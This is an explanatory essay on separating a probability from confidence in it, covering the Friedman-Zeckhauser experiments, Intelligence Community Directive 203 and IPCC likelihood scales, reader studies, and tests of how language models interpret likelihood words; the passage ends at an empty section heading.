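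People can also confuse a confidence rating with the probability itself. In 2002, American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this could have meant a probability of about 90%, or one nearer 60% with most analysts agreeing that the judgment was likely to be correct. A paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, reports that the confusion persists, partly because the same factors determine both the probability and the confidence level.

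Separate figures can also cause confusion if nobody combines them. Obama heard estimates ranging from 30% or 40% to 95%, and he called the discussion confusing. In a radio interview carried by WUSF (2014), Friedman said that Obama treated the question as a coin flip, and so implicitly gave the most weight to the lowest and least credible estimates. (With equal weights, estimates of 40%, 60% and 95% average 65%.) Friedman would have given the president one probability, a weighted average of the analysts' views, and separately told him how confident they were in it.

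The economist John Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, disputes that Obama ever concluded the odds were even. He quotes Obama's later complaint that the discussion had produced "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". On this reading, Obama objected to the numbers themselves, and a better average would not have satisfied him. A separate statement of confidence might have helped if it had told him why the analysts were unsure.

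Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015) argued in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that confidence is most useful when it indicates how much new information might shift a probability. In their later article, they give the other two kinds a larger role, mainly on ethical and political grounds. They accept that in standard decision theory the reliability of the evidence does not directly affect which action is best. But many people think that a government should not harm anyone without concrete justification, just as courts exclude hearsay even when it would persuade a jury.

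### How officials used the three kinds

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested these ideas in August 2016 on 223 national security professionals at the National War College in Washington, most of them American military officers. Each participant read three short scenarios about proposed actions: a raid to rescue hostages, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist, and restrictions on air travel in response to a reported plot.

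In each scenario, analysts gave one of two probabilities, 15 percentage points apart, such as 60% or 75% that the hostages were in the compound. The analysts then described each kind of confidence in a single phrase. They had either little or a lot of reliable evidence, their disagreement was either minimal or significant, and further investigation either could or would not substantially change their assessment. The researchers randomized the probability and the three phrases independently, so they could estimate the effect of each one separately.

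The officials rated their agreement with four statements on a seven-point scale. The table gives the average change in agreement reported in the supplement to *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*.

| Change in the scenario | Approve the proposal | Gather more information first | Acting is ethically problematic | Hard to defend to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 15 points higher | +0.82 | −0.53 | −0.38 | −0.51 |
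| More reliable evidence | +0.25* | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.46 |
| Less disagreement | +0.39 | −0.46 | −0.30 | −0.38 |
| Less responsive to new information | +0.27 | −0.59 | −0.05* | −0.14* |

\* Not statistically significant at the 5% level. For reliable evidence and approval, p = 0.06.

Each kind of confidence significantly affected at least two of the four ratings. The three effects on approval add up to 0.91, slightly more than the effect of raising the probability by 15 points. In line with the theory, responsiveness affected the rating of whether to gather more information at least twice as much as any other rating, and the reliability of the evidence mattered most for whether officials could defend the action to the public.

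The researchers expected disagreement to matter most for the ethical and political ratings, but its largest effect was on the wish to gather more information. When the analysts said that their assessment could change, average support for gathering information was 5.32 with significant disagreement and 5.19 with minimal disagreement, a difference that could easily be chance. When the analysts said it would not change, the averages were 5.01 and 4.31. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that officials first asked whether a delay would teach them anything, and that when the answer was no, they still hesitated if the analysts disagreed. Or some officials may not have believed that an assessment was settled while the analysts were still arguing about it.

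Some of the smaller effects depend on the choice of statistical model. With a different model, the effects of responsiveness on approval (p = 0.09) and of reliability on gathering information (p = 0.06) are no longer significant.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also warn against using any of these numbers to estimate the size of an effect on real decisions. A survey cannot reproduce the pressures of a real crisis, and the effects depend on how strongly the researchers worded each phrase. They know of no real case in which officials discussed all three kinds together. The experiment shows that officials respond to the distinctions when someone spells them out.

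### Whether untrained forecasters can tell them apart

Reporting three kinds of confidence is useful only if forecasters can tell them apart. In June 2016, Friedman and Zeckhauser recruited 1,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each person answered ten political questions drawn at random from a list of 20, such as whether Hillary Clinton would win that year's presidential election.

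After giving a probability, respondents rated their agreement with three statements on a five-point scale. The first was that they could defend the estimate with a substantial amount of reliable information. The second was that reasonable people could give substantially different answers, and the third was that their own answer could change substantially with further study. The researchers reversed the scales for the last two so that a higher number always meant more confidence.

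Respondents gave all three kinds the same rating in only 17% of forecasts, and in 25% their ratings differed by at least three points. Range and responsiveness had a correlation of 0.53, while reliability had a correlation of only 0.27 with range and 0.34 with responsiveness.

Careless answers could also produce low correlations, so the researchers checked whether the ratings differed systematically from question to question. For each kind of confidence, they compared each question's average rating with that of a baseline question about American deaths in Iraq, adjusting for the other two ratings, personal characteristics and how far the respondent's probability was from 50%. Of these differences, 65% were significant at the 5% level and 40% at the 0.1% level. Only one question showed no significant difference for any of the three kinds of confidence.

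The question about Clinton's election is the clearest example. After the adjustments, respondents rated their evidence 0.36 points more reliable than on the baseline question and their answers 0.63 points less likely to change. But they also rated reasonable disagreement as more likely, which lowered their confidence on that scale by 0.47 points. On the question of whether American forces would kill or capture Ayman al-Zawahiri, then the leader of al-Qaeda, respondents rated their evidence 0.58 points less reliable than on the baseline question. The share of significant results depends partly on which question serves as the baseline, so the pattern is more informative than the exact figure of 65%.

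Ratings were higher for more extreme probabilities. With the other measures held constant, reliability ratings were about one point higher for forecasts of 0% or 100% than for forecasts of 50%. Responsiveness ratings were about 0.6 points higher, and range ratings about 0.3. Respondents may have had better evidence for their extreme forecasts, or they may have partly confused being sure of an outcome with being sure of a probability.

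Friedman and Zeckhauser regard untrained and possibly inattentive respondents as a hard test, and expect professional analysts to do better. But each statement described one of the three kinds in plain words, so the respondents did not have to come up with the kinds themselves. The experiment also did not test whether the ratings were right, for example by having people study a question further and measuring how far their answers moved.

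### Reporting resilience

Forecasters who are unsure of a probability often state it vaguely, saying "fairly unlikely" or "roughly 10%" when their best estimate is 12%. Gregory Lewis argued against this habit in a 2020 Effective Altruism Forum post, *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*. Resilience corresponds to low responsiveness, the third kind of confidence. A forecaster following his proposal might say, "The governor has a 72% chance of re-election, and another day's work would probably move my figure by about eight points."

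Rounding loses information without showing how unsure the forecaster is. A listener who hears "roughly 10%" cannot tell whether the forecaster would be surprised if the right figure were 30%. If the right figure is 12%, reporting 10% adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score, but the error may matter more in a later calculation. If a flood would cost 50 million, rounding its probability from 12% to 10% lowers the estimated expected loss from 6 million to 5 million.

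A forecaster can predict the size of a revision but not its direction. If the 72% is equally likely to become 64% or 80%, the average is still 72%. If the forecaster expects it to rise on average, they should raise it now. *Ways of describing the "trustworthiness" of probabilities* quotes the AI researcher Nate Soares as saying that someone can, without inconsistency, give an event a probability of 50% and still expect to hold a very different figure decades later.

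The same collection quotes the philosopher Amanda Askell, who thinks many people refuse to give probabilities because they expect to revise them. If so, they could give an exact figure and say how resilient it is, without implying that it is settled. Defenders of imprecise probabilities would not accept this as a full answer, because they object to the exact figure itself, even if the forecaster says it may change.

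Critics of the proposal worry that listeners will take "12%" as a sign of expertise and ignore the qualification that follows. Listeners may also anchor on the number, staying too close to it when they form their own view. Defenders reply that people anchor on round numbers too, so they may as well hear the forecaster's best estimate. Experiments on readers would be needed to tell which effect is larger. Critics also object that "about eight points" is itself a guess and may seem as falsely precise as the original figure. A forecaster can reduce this problem by describing the likely movement more loosely than the probability. The longer wording is also a nuisance when little depends on the answer.

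It is harder to say what the forecast should be resilient to. For a coin, the forecaster can specify ten more tosses, but an editor's note on the EA Forum's *Credal resilience* page points out that the most important uses are for one-off events, which have no such obvious measure. The forecaster could estimate how far their figure would move after five more hours of work, or how far it is from what a panel of skilled forecasters would say. These amounts can be very different, so forecasters have to specify which one they mean. A separate question is whether they can estimate either amount accurately.

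Even a precise statement of resilience covers only one of the three kinds of confidence. As Askell notes, resilience can come from a strong prior as well as from evidence, so the statement would be the same for coin A and the newly minted coin. In spring 2011, an analyst could have told Obama that the probability for Abbottabad was unlikely to change. This would have been true because nobody could feasibly learn more, but a listener might have taken it to mean that the evidence was strong.

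## Official scales for likelihood and confidence, and how readers take them

American intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, both have rules for reporting a probability separately from confidence in it. Each set of rules has a table that gives a range of numbers for each likelihood word, but no such table for confidence ratings, which combine several judgments about the evidence into a word such as "low" or "high".

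### Directive 203

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the standards for analysis at the American intelligence agencies, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees. The current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), replaced a 2007 version and has since had technical amendments on staff training and the ombuds who hears analysts' concerns. ODNI still listed the directive in July 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance*, recent Defense Intelligence Agency guidance also directs analysts to follow it.

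An analyst who expresses a probability in words must use one of two sets of terms.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

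Neighbouring ranges share an endpoint, so a 20% chance can be called "very unlikely" or "unlikely". No term covers a probability below 1% or above 99%, so an analyst has no term for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a coup. ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use only one of the two sets of terms, and those who mix them must add a note that the paired terms mean the same thing.

Analysts must also report how confident they are in the basis for each major judgment. Their confidence may depend on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and their own understanding of the topic. Where appropriate, they should name indicators that would change the level of uncertainty. These indicators partly show how responsive a judgment is to new information, which is one of the three meanings of confidence in the previous section.

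US intelligence analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood word in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University traces this rule to complaints from senior officials who found the combination confusing. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered analysts to state the two separately in the President's Daily Brief and in the work of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates. The 2015 directive extended the rule to all the agencies.

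US intelligence agencies have not always followed the rule against stating a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. In its declassified assessment of the origins of COVID-19, the US Intelligence Community (2021) wrote that most agencies judged "with low confidence" that the virus "probably was not genetically engineered". The official definitions imply that the probability is between 55% and 80% and the evidence is weak. But a reader could also take "low confidence" as a reason to lower the probability, and end up near 50%.

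### Three confidence levels without a common unit

Directive 203 mentions "high confidence" only as an example and defines no confidence levels. The three usual levels (high, moderate and low) come from the National Intelligence Council, which explained its terms in a text box in its reports. Mediaite's *No, U.S. Intelligence Has Not Concluded Russian Bounty Story Was a ‘Hoax’* quotes one set of official definitions. High confidence means that analysts have few gaps in their information, rely on few assumptions, see little potential for deception and have considered alternatives. Moderate confidence generally means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher rating. Analysts should rarely claim high confidence in a forecast several years ahead.

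These definitions list considerations without showing how to weigh them against each other. An analyst might have excellent sources but rely on two doubtful assumptions, while a colleague has weaker sources and needs no assumptions. The definitions do not show which of them should be more confident, or by how much. Likelihood words avoid this problem because every consideration affects the same quantity, the probability of the event. A manager can average 60% and 80%, but cannot average "moderate" and "high" without first deciding how far apart they are.

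According to the National Intelligence University, the agencies generally accept the three confidence levels but disagree about the criteria for assigning them. All emphasize the quality of the sources most. Some also consider the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the potential for deception. Analysts seem to choose "moderate" by default for most products, which makes the rating even less informative.

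The university also describes earlier attempts to use a more definite scale. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried giving a percentage for the probability of a judgment and a letter for confidence in the source material, but soon abandoned this. In 1984 an intelligence committee produced a "Confidence Level Table" that matched likelihood expressions to numerical ranges. The table could use a single numerical scale only because it used "confidence" as another name for likelihood.

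To show that the two reports are related, the university invents a judgment that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade Freedonia tomorrow, made with low confidence, and calls the combination nonsensical. That is true of this example but not of every near-certain judgment made with low confidence. Invasions are rare on any given day. If the background probability is 1 in 1,000, raising it to 95% takes evidence about 19,000 times more probable if an invasion is coming than if it is not. An analyst with evidence that strong would hardly report low confidence. But an analyst with no sources in Sylvania could sensibly write that it almost certainly will not invade tomorrow, and add that confidence is low because the judgment is based only on the rarity of invasions.

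Readers also can't tell from a low confidence rating why confidence is low. In January 2025 the CIA released a judgment, made with low confidence, that COVID-19 was more likely to have come from a laboratory than from nature. Fortune (2025) told readers that the rating suggested the evidence was "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory". "More likely" is vague too, because it fits both a probability of 75% and one of 52%, which is a "roughly even chance" under Directive 203.

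### Evidence, agreement and likelihood at the IPCC

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the IPCC's system. The IPCC also used the note for its Sixth Assessment Report, completed in 2023. A team assesses a finding in four steps.

1. It rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research point the same way.
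2. It rates the agreement about the finding as low, medium or high.
3. It combines the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high.
4. If it can quantify the uncertainty, it may give a likelihood term or a numerical probability.

The third step uses a grid with three levels of evidence along one side and three levels of agreement along the other. Confidence increases towards the corner with robust evidence and high agreement, but the grid does not assign a confidence level to each cell. Two teams can both follow the guidance and still rate a finding with medium evidence and high agreement differently, one as "medium confidence" and the other as "high". Each team must therefore describe the evidence and agreement behind its rating in a "traceable account" in its chapter.

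When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report that without assigning a confidence level. They should reserve "low" and "very low" confidence for matters of major concern, and explain why they are including such a finding. A published report therefore contains fewer low ratings than it would if authors rated every finding.

To use a likelihood term, authors must have strong evidence and be able to put a number on the finding. If they know that rainfall will increase but not by how much, or know only the order of magnitude of a change, they give only a confidence level. If they can give a range for the change, they should add a likelihood for that range where possible. If they can determine the probability of an event, they give its likelihood. Their confidence in the finding should then be high or very high, and they may leave the confidence level out.

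| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| virtually certain | 99–100% |
| very likely | 90–100% |
| likely | 66–100% |
| about as likely as not | 33–66% |
| unlikely | 0–33% |
| very unlikely | 0–10% |
| exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Most of these ranges overlap, unlike those in Directive 203. An outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely", although authors would normally choose the stronger term. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer an explicit range, such as 90–95%, or a full distribution when there is enough information. They also forbid authors to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. The term would suit coin A, which landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses. Nobody has tossed coin B, so authors would have to say instead that the evidence is limited.

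The IPCC once defined confidence as a numerical chance of being correct. In an extract from its Fourth Assessment Report on the personal website martinhedberg.se, "very high confidence" means at least a 9 out of 10 chance. The extract also distinguishes confidence from likelihood, giving the example of high confidence that two rolls of a die will not both give a six. But a chance of being correct is a first-order probability, the same quantity as answer confidence. An author who had 90% confidence that an outcome was 70% likely would have had to explain what it meant for the 70% to be correct.

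The IPCC's working groups also used the scales differently. *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017) reports that the physical science group mostly used likelihood, the impacts group used both scales, and the group on reducing emissions used only evidence and agreement. The 2010 guidance removed the odds from the confidence scale and states that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". This ended one confusion, but it also left the ratings without a common unit.

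### One judgment under both systems

Suppose a draft report contains the sentence "We are fairly confident that the river will run dry next summer." The authors think the probability is 70%. In one case, they have two models that roughly agree and a few years of readings from three gauges. In the other, they have fifty years of readings and many independent models that agree closely. The table shows how the judgment could be worded under each set of rules.

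| | Two models, three gauges | Fifty years of readings, many models |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 203 | The river will probably run dry next summer. We have low confidence in this judgment because it relies on two models and three gauges. | The river will probably run dry next summer. We have high confidence in this judgment because many independent models agree and the records cover fifty years. |
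| IPCC guidance | The river will run dry next summer (low confidence). | The river is likely to run dry next summer. |

Under Directive 203, the first sentence is the same in both cases, and the second describes the difference in the evidence. Under a strict reading of the IPCC guidance, authors leave out the probability when the evidence is thin. A farmer who reads "low confidence" then has to guess whether the authors had 70% or 95% in mind. The IPCC's rule prevents authors from giving a precise-looking figure that the evidence may not support, but anyone deciding whether to plant a crop still needs a probability, and the authors are better placed than the farmer to supply one.

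In practice, IPCC reports combine the two scales. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) quotes a sentence that calls a certain level of warming "very unlikely" and ends with "medium confidence" in brackets. The guidance lets authors omit the confidence level beside a probability only if the level is high or very high, which suggests that they may give a probability with a lower level as long as they state it. A third version of the thin case would then be "The river is likely to run dry next summer (low confidence)."

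The same word can also mean different things in the two systems. A 60% chance that the river will run dry is "likely" under Directive 203 but "about as likely as not" under the IPCC scale. An 85% chance is "very likely" under the directive but only "likely" under the IPCC scale.

Authors can often express more confidence by giving a less precise probability. Kause and colleagues cite a proposal by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill that a wider probability range deserves more confidence because it is more likely to include the right value. Authors working from three river gauges might have low confidence that the probability of a dry river is between 66% and 75%, but high confidence that it is between 40% and 95%. Each confidence rating would then apply to a stated range, which makes it easier to interpret, although the rating would still have no unit.

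### How people read likelihood words

Most people prefer to communicate uncertainty in words. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, notes that the preference is stronger when the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. One possible reason is that a vague word lets speakers hint that they are unsure of their own probability. An official table limits this flexibility, because "likely" must mean 55–80% whether the evidence is good or bad. A separate confidence rating is supposed to convey how sure the speaker is of that probability.

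The tables work only if readers know them. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues asked members of the public in 24 countries to put numbers on the IPCC's terms, using 25 samples and 17 languages. On average, people gave values closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 25%, when the IPCC means at most 10%, will think a risk is at least two and a half times as large as intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside each term, people's answers moved closer to the official meanings, and people distinguished better between the terms.

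In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test of the terms in Directive 203 with 924 participants. Without any guidance, 32% of answers on average matched the official range. Printing the range in brackets after each term raised the figure to 66%. Letting readers open the full table in another window, or see the range by hovering over the term, made no substantial difference, so a table at the front of a report probably helps few readers.

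Words may be unnecessary when numbers are given. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, compared words, numbers and both together in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers, with or without words, led to better agreement with the official scheme than words alone. Adding words to numbers did not improve agreement, so Mandel and Irwin question the advice to print both. Budescu and colleagues' finding that adding numbers to words helps is compatible with this result, but the two papers lead to different recommendations for an organisation that is free to drop the words.

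Experts misread the terms too. Kause and colleagues surveyed scientists who were contributing to IPCC reports in 2018. The survey was opened by 346 of them, and the number who answered varied by question. Participants gave a lower and an upper probability for "likely" and "very unlikely", each with either high or medium confidence. Each participant saw all four combinations twice, once alone and once in a sentence from a report. The researchers counted a range as accurate if it fell entirely within the official one.

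| Combination | Ranges within the official one |
|---|---|
| likely, high confidence | 50% |
| likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

This test is demanding because a range of 60–80% for "likely" counts as wrong even though most of it is correct. The average range for "very unlikely" was about 16 points wide, too wide to fit within the official ten. Still, the participants were some of the people who write the reports. Of the 111 who identified with a single discipline and answered these questions, 29% gave no accurate range in eight attempts, compared with 8% of the 39 who identified with several disciplines.

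Familiarity with the guidance varied by field. Among physical scientists, 87% were familiar or very familiar with it and 81% said they followed it always or very often, though these figures come from only 16 people. Among social scientists and engineers, 64% were familiar or very familiar with it and about half said they followed it always or very often. Some social scientists complained that the scale did not suit research on human choices, and one asked how anyone could state the likelihood that mainstream economics is right.

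### Do readers merge the two reports?

The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability of 66–100%, whether confidence is medium or high. But when Kause and colleagues replaced "high confidence" with "medium confidence", participants' ranges became 3.4 percentage points wider on average (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), and both ends moved towards 50%.

The wider ranges make some sense, since lower confidence means that the authors are less sure. The movement towards 50% is harder to defend, because it means that participants treated lower confidence as a less extreme probability. This shift also explains how the ranges for "medium confidence" could be wider yet less accurate. If a participant changes 70–90% to 55–80%, the range widens by five points but no longer falls within 66–100%.

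The effect of context is less clear. In the paper's results, ranges were slightly narrower for terms in real report sentences (19.4 points) than for terms alone (21.4 points), but the abstract reports the opposite.

Irwin and Mandel (2023) found the same confusion among readers of intelligence. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* reports two experiments with 481 and 624 participants, the first including 41 intelligence analysts. Participants translated likelihood words and confidence levels into numbers. The confidence level affected where they placed their ranges more than how wide they made them, whereas under the official definitions a lower level should mainly have widened the ranges. Both the analysts and the other participants made this mistake, although 41 analysts are too few to show how much training helps.

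Writers also merge the two scales. Kause and colleagues cite interviews in which some IPCC authors regarded confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others thought of confidence as a judgment about the quality of a likelihood estimate. *Looking at the Fine Print*, a commentary from Saylor Academy, considers an American estimate on Iran that gave a confidence level but no likelihood. Readers could take "confidence" there to mean either how the analysts felt or how likely the claim was. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) note that survey questions about people's confidence in their political knowledge often use the word to mean likelihood.

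The mistake can lead readers to take a statement about evidence as a denial. In 2021 American officials said that the agencies had low to moderate confidence in reports that Russia had offered bounties to encourage attacks on American troops in Afghanistan. Some commentators treated this as an admission that the story was false. The headline of Mediaite's article corrects that error.

The National War College experiment, in which officials responded to separate descriptions of evidence, disagreement and possible new information, seems more encouraging, but it measured the officials' support for actions rather than their own probabilities. Officials who read that the evidence was thin may have been less willing to approve a raid because they mentally lowered the analysts' 75%. This explanation fits their answers about gathering more information less well, because a statement that the assessment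 could change increased support for more research without significantly changing how ethical the action seemed. The descriptions were also full phrases, while Irwin and Mandel tested bare labels, so readers may separate probability from confidence more easily when a writer explains what is wrong with the evidence.

It may sometimes be reasonable for a reader to adjust a probability because of a low confidence rating. The reader may suspect that the analyst has not allowed for the weakness of the evidence, and some analysts do overreact to thin evidence. *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, a preprint (Jackisch, 2026), gives a rule for making that allowance. The analyst starts with a base rate, meaning how often such events happen in comparable cases, and then forms a separate probability from the details of the case. Confidence determines how far to move from the base rate towards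 that second probability. Suppose the base rate is 10% and the details suggest 60%. If moderate confidence meant going halfway, the final probability would be 35%.

The proposal measures confidence as the share of the distance travelled. But it also merges confidence into the probability, so a reader who sees only "35%" cannot tell whether the evidence was weak or whether strong evidence pointed to 35%. It can also discount for weak evidence twice, because an analyst's 60% may already account for the base rate and the thin evidence.

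Readers who adjust a probability for limited confidence on their own tend to move it towards 50%, even though the base rate may be far from 50%. If scientists describe the collapse of an ocean current as very unlikely with medium confidence, a reader who raises the probability from 5% to 20% quadruples the estimated risk. A low base rate might have justified lowering it instead.

People who assign confidence levels have a similar problem. Kause and colleagues gave participants seven combinations of evidence and agreement and asked them to choose a confidence level for each. Participants gave higher levels when the evidence was more robust and when agreement was greater, and evidence counted slightly more. This is broadly what the guidance intends. But when both evidence and agreement were low, only 12% chose not to assign a level, although the guidance asks authors to report only the two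 ratings in that case. One participant objected that evidence and agreement could not be "squashed into a single confidence statement".

### Direct and indirect uncertainty

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) classifies these reports by whether they express direct or indirect uncertainty. Direct uncertainty is about the fact, number or hypothesis itself, and people can express it as a range or a probability, as in "unemployment is between 4.1% and 4.5%." Indirect uncertainty is about the quality of the knowledge behind the claim, such as whether the studies were large and well designed. An example is "this figure comes from a small survey."

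The likelihood tables deal with direct uncertainty and the confidence ratings mostly with indirect uncertainty. Confidence in a probability can take either form. For coin A, a forecaster could say that the chance of heads is between 0.47 and 0.53, or that the estimate comes from 1,000 tosses. The range shows how large the error might be, and the number of tosses is a reason to trust the range. If a forecaster says only that the evidence is poor, readers have a reason to doubt the estimate but must guess how far off it might be.

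*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested whether stating uncertainty about a number directly damages trust, as organisations often fear. Its five experiments involved 5,780 people in total and covered subjects such as immigration and global warming. One ran on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from verbal statements, such as a warning that the true figure could be higher or lower, while numerical ranges reduced trust very little.

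Ratings of evidence quality can have a larger effect on how people use a finding. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of indirect uncertainty in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19*. In two experiments, they showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about how well eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. Some people read that the quality of the evidence was high, some read that it was low, and others saw no rating. Those who saw the low rating trusted the information less than those who saw no rating, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and thought eye protection was less effective. In one experiment, they also said they were less likely to wear it than people who saw the high rating.

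Every version of the graphic gave the same figures for effectiveness, so it was the low rating that changed how effective people thought the measure was. People in the IPCC and intelligence studies similarly merged likelihood and confidence. The response may be reasonable here, though, because many treatments that look effective in poor studies turn out to be less effective in better ones.

People who saw no rating answered much like those who read that the evidence was high quality. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making in a public health context* (Schneider and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern in three later experiments with 6,489 participants. A low rating reduced both trust in the information and its use in decisions, and a statement that the quality was uncertain had a similar effect. Giving a reason for the rating made no difference,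 which is evidence against the idea that readers respond more precisely when a writer explains why confidence is low. The War College officials did respond differently to different descriptions, but they had a different task, and no experiment described here gave both groups the same wording.

The results on trust are easier to reconcile. A numerical range usually keeps the central estimate and limits how wrong it could be, whereas the words "low quality" set no limit. Van der Bles and colleagues also found that vague words reduced trust more than numbers did. An organisation that wants to keep its readers' trust therefore has an incentive to publish a range and omit the quality rating, even when the range comes from poor evidence.

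If readers assume that unrated evidence is good, omitting a rating can mislead them. The assumption fits IPCC reports, which may leave out the confidence level only when it is high or very high. Directive 203 has no such convention, so an intelligence report that gives a likelihood word and no confidence level may rest on excellent sources or on a single informant, and many readers will probably assume the sources are excellent.

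## How language models handle likelihood words and confidence ratings

Under Directive 203, analysts give a likelihood word and a separate confidence rating. A language model will give both if asked, but it is hard to tell whether models do worse on the rating, because researchers have tested the two in very different ways. The tests of likelihood words are more straightforward.

### Putting numbers on likelihood words

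Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to convert 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into numbers from 0 to 100. The models ranged from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to small models that run on a personal computer. Each prompt explained that 0 means the event will definitely not happen, 50 is a coin flip and 100 means it definitely will. The researchers asked each question ten times and compared the average answers with a human benchmark that Mosteller and Youtz compiled from 20 earlier studies.

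On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people do, and they almost all agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. That gap is hard to interpret because some people take "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50. The average of 37 describes neither group, while the models' average is close to the second group's interpretation.

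For most of the other words, the models' numbers were somewhat higher than people's. Petridis and colleagues report how far the numbers for each pair of opposites are from adding up to 100. The numbers for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 85 for people and about 96 for the models, so the models placed the two words about five points higher on average.

| Pair of opposites | Sum for people | Sum for models | Average gap per word |
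|---|---|---|---|
| impossible, certain | 98 | 99.9 | 1.0 |
| very unlikely, very likely | 93 | 95.7 | 1.4 |
| improbable, probable | 84 | 91.3 | 3.6 |
| unlikely, likely | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 |

If a model writes that a side effect is "unlikely", readers will therefore tend to imagine a slightly lower probability than the model assigns to that word. The gap may be larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but the difference averaged only 2.1 points and was at the edge of statistical significance. All these gaps are small compared with the 25-point range that Directive 203 sets for "unlikely".

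Asking for a short explanation as well made most models' numbers more consistent, but no closer to people's. A few models became less reliable. GPT-5.4-nano sometimes gave "impossible" a probability of 50%, and once 90%. Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how often the text of the question would occur in ordinary writing.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model interprets likelihood words the same way it uses them. They gave the model a number, asked for a word or short phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number that phrase represents. If a model turned 72 into "likely" and "likely" back into 75, its error would be 3 points. Each model repeated this process 150 times.

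A model that always ended at 50, whatever the first number was, would have an average error of about 25 points. GPT-5.5 had the lowest error, at 4.5 points, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 6.6. Some error is unavoidable because one phrase has to cover many numbers. If an analyst always chose the correct term from Directive 203 and a reader always took it to mean the middle of its range, their average error would be about 4.7 points for numbers spread evenly from 1 to 99. The best models' error is therefore about the same as that of the official scale applied perfectly.

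Small models did much worse. The error was 4.6 points for GPT-5, 9.0 for GPT-5.4-mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4-nano. Four of the 19 models did worse than always answering 50, and for one, Mistral-7B, the final numbers had no statistically detectable relation to the starting ones. A low error shows only that a model is consistent with itself. A model that used "likely" for 30% and also read it as 30% would score perfectly while misleading its readers.

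An earlier study, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal's *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024), found larger gaps for some words. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a survey of 123 people on 17 expressions. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of them and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median answer differed from people's by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 points for "probable", "unlikely", "little chance" and "we doubt". It matched people's for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even".

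The gaps in the 2026 study may be smaller because its methods differed, so they do not prove that models have improved. Tang and colleagues put the expressions in short sentences, compared medians instead of averages and used a different human benchmark. In their results, the more capable GPT-4 generally differed more from people than GPT-3.5 did.

They also found that the language of the question can change a model's estimate. GPT-4's median estimates for "we doubt" in Chinese and English differed by 40 points, and GPT-3.5's differed by 65. Translation may partly explain this, since a common Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect". For most other expressions, the results were similar in both languages.

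Choosing a likelihood word to fit data is harder than interpreting one. In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 20 measurements and asked it to complete a sentence about the next one. One question lists 20 heights, 12 of them below 99, and asks whether the next will be below 99. The probability is about 60%, and the model had to choose from five phrases ranging from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not". GPT-4 beat random guessing on all four of the researchers' measures of consistency but scored well below perfect on most. It tended to keep the same phrase across a series of questions in which the probability should have risen. Asking it to reason step by step clearly helped on only one measure.

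### When the model has its own view of the statement

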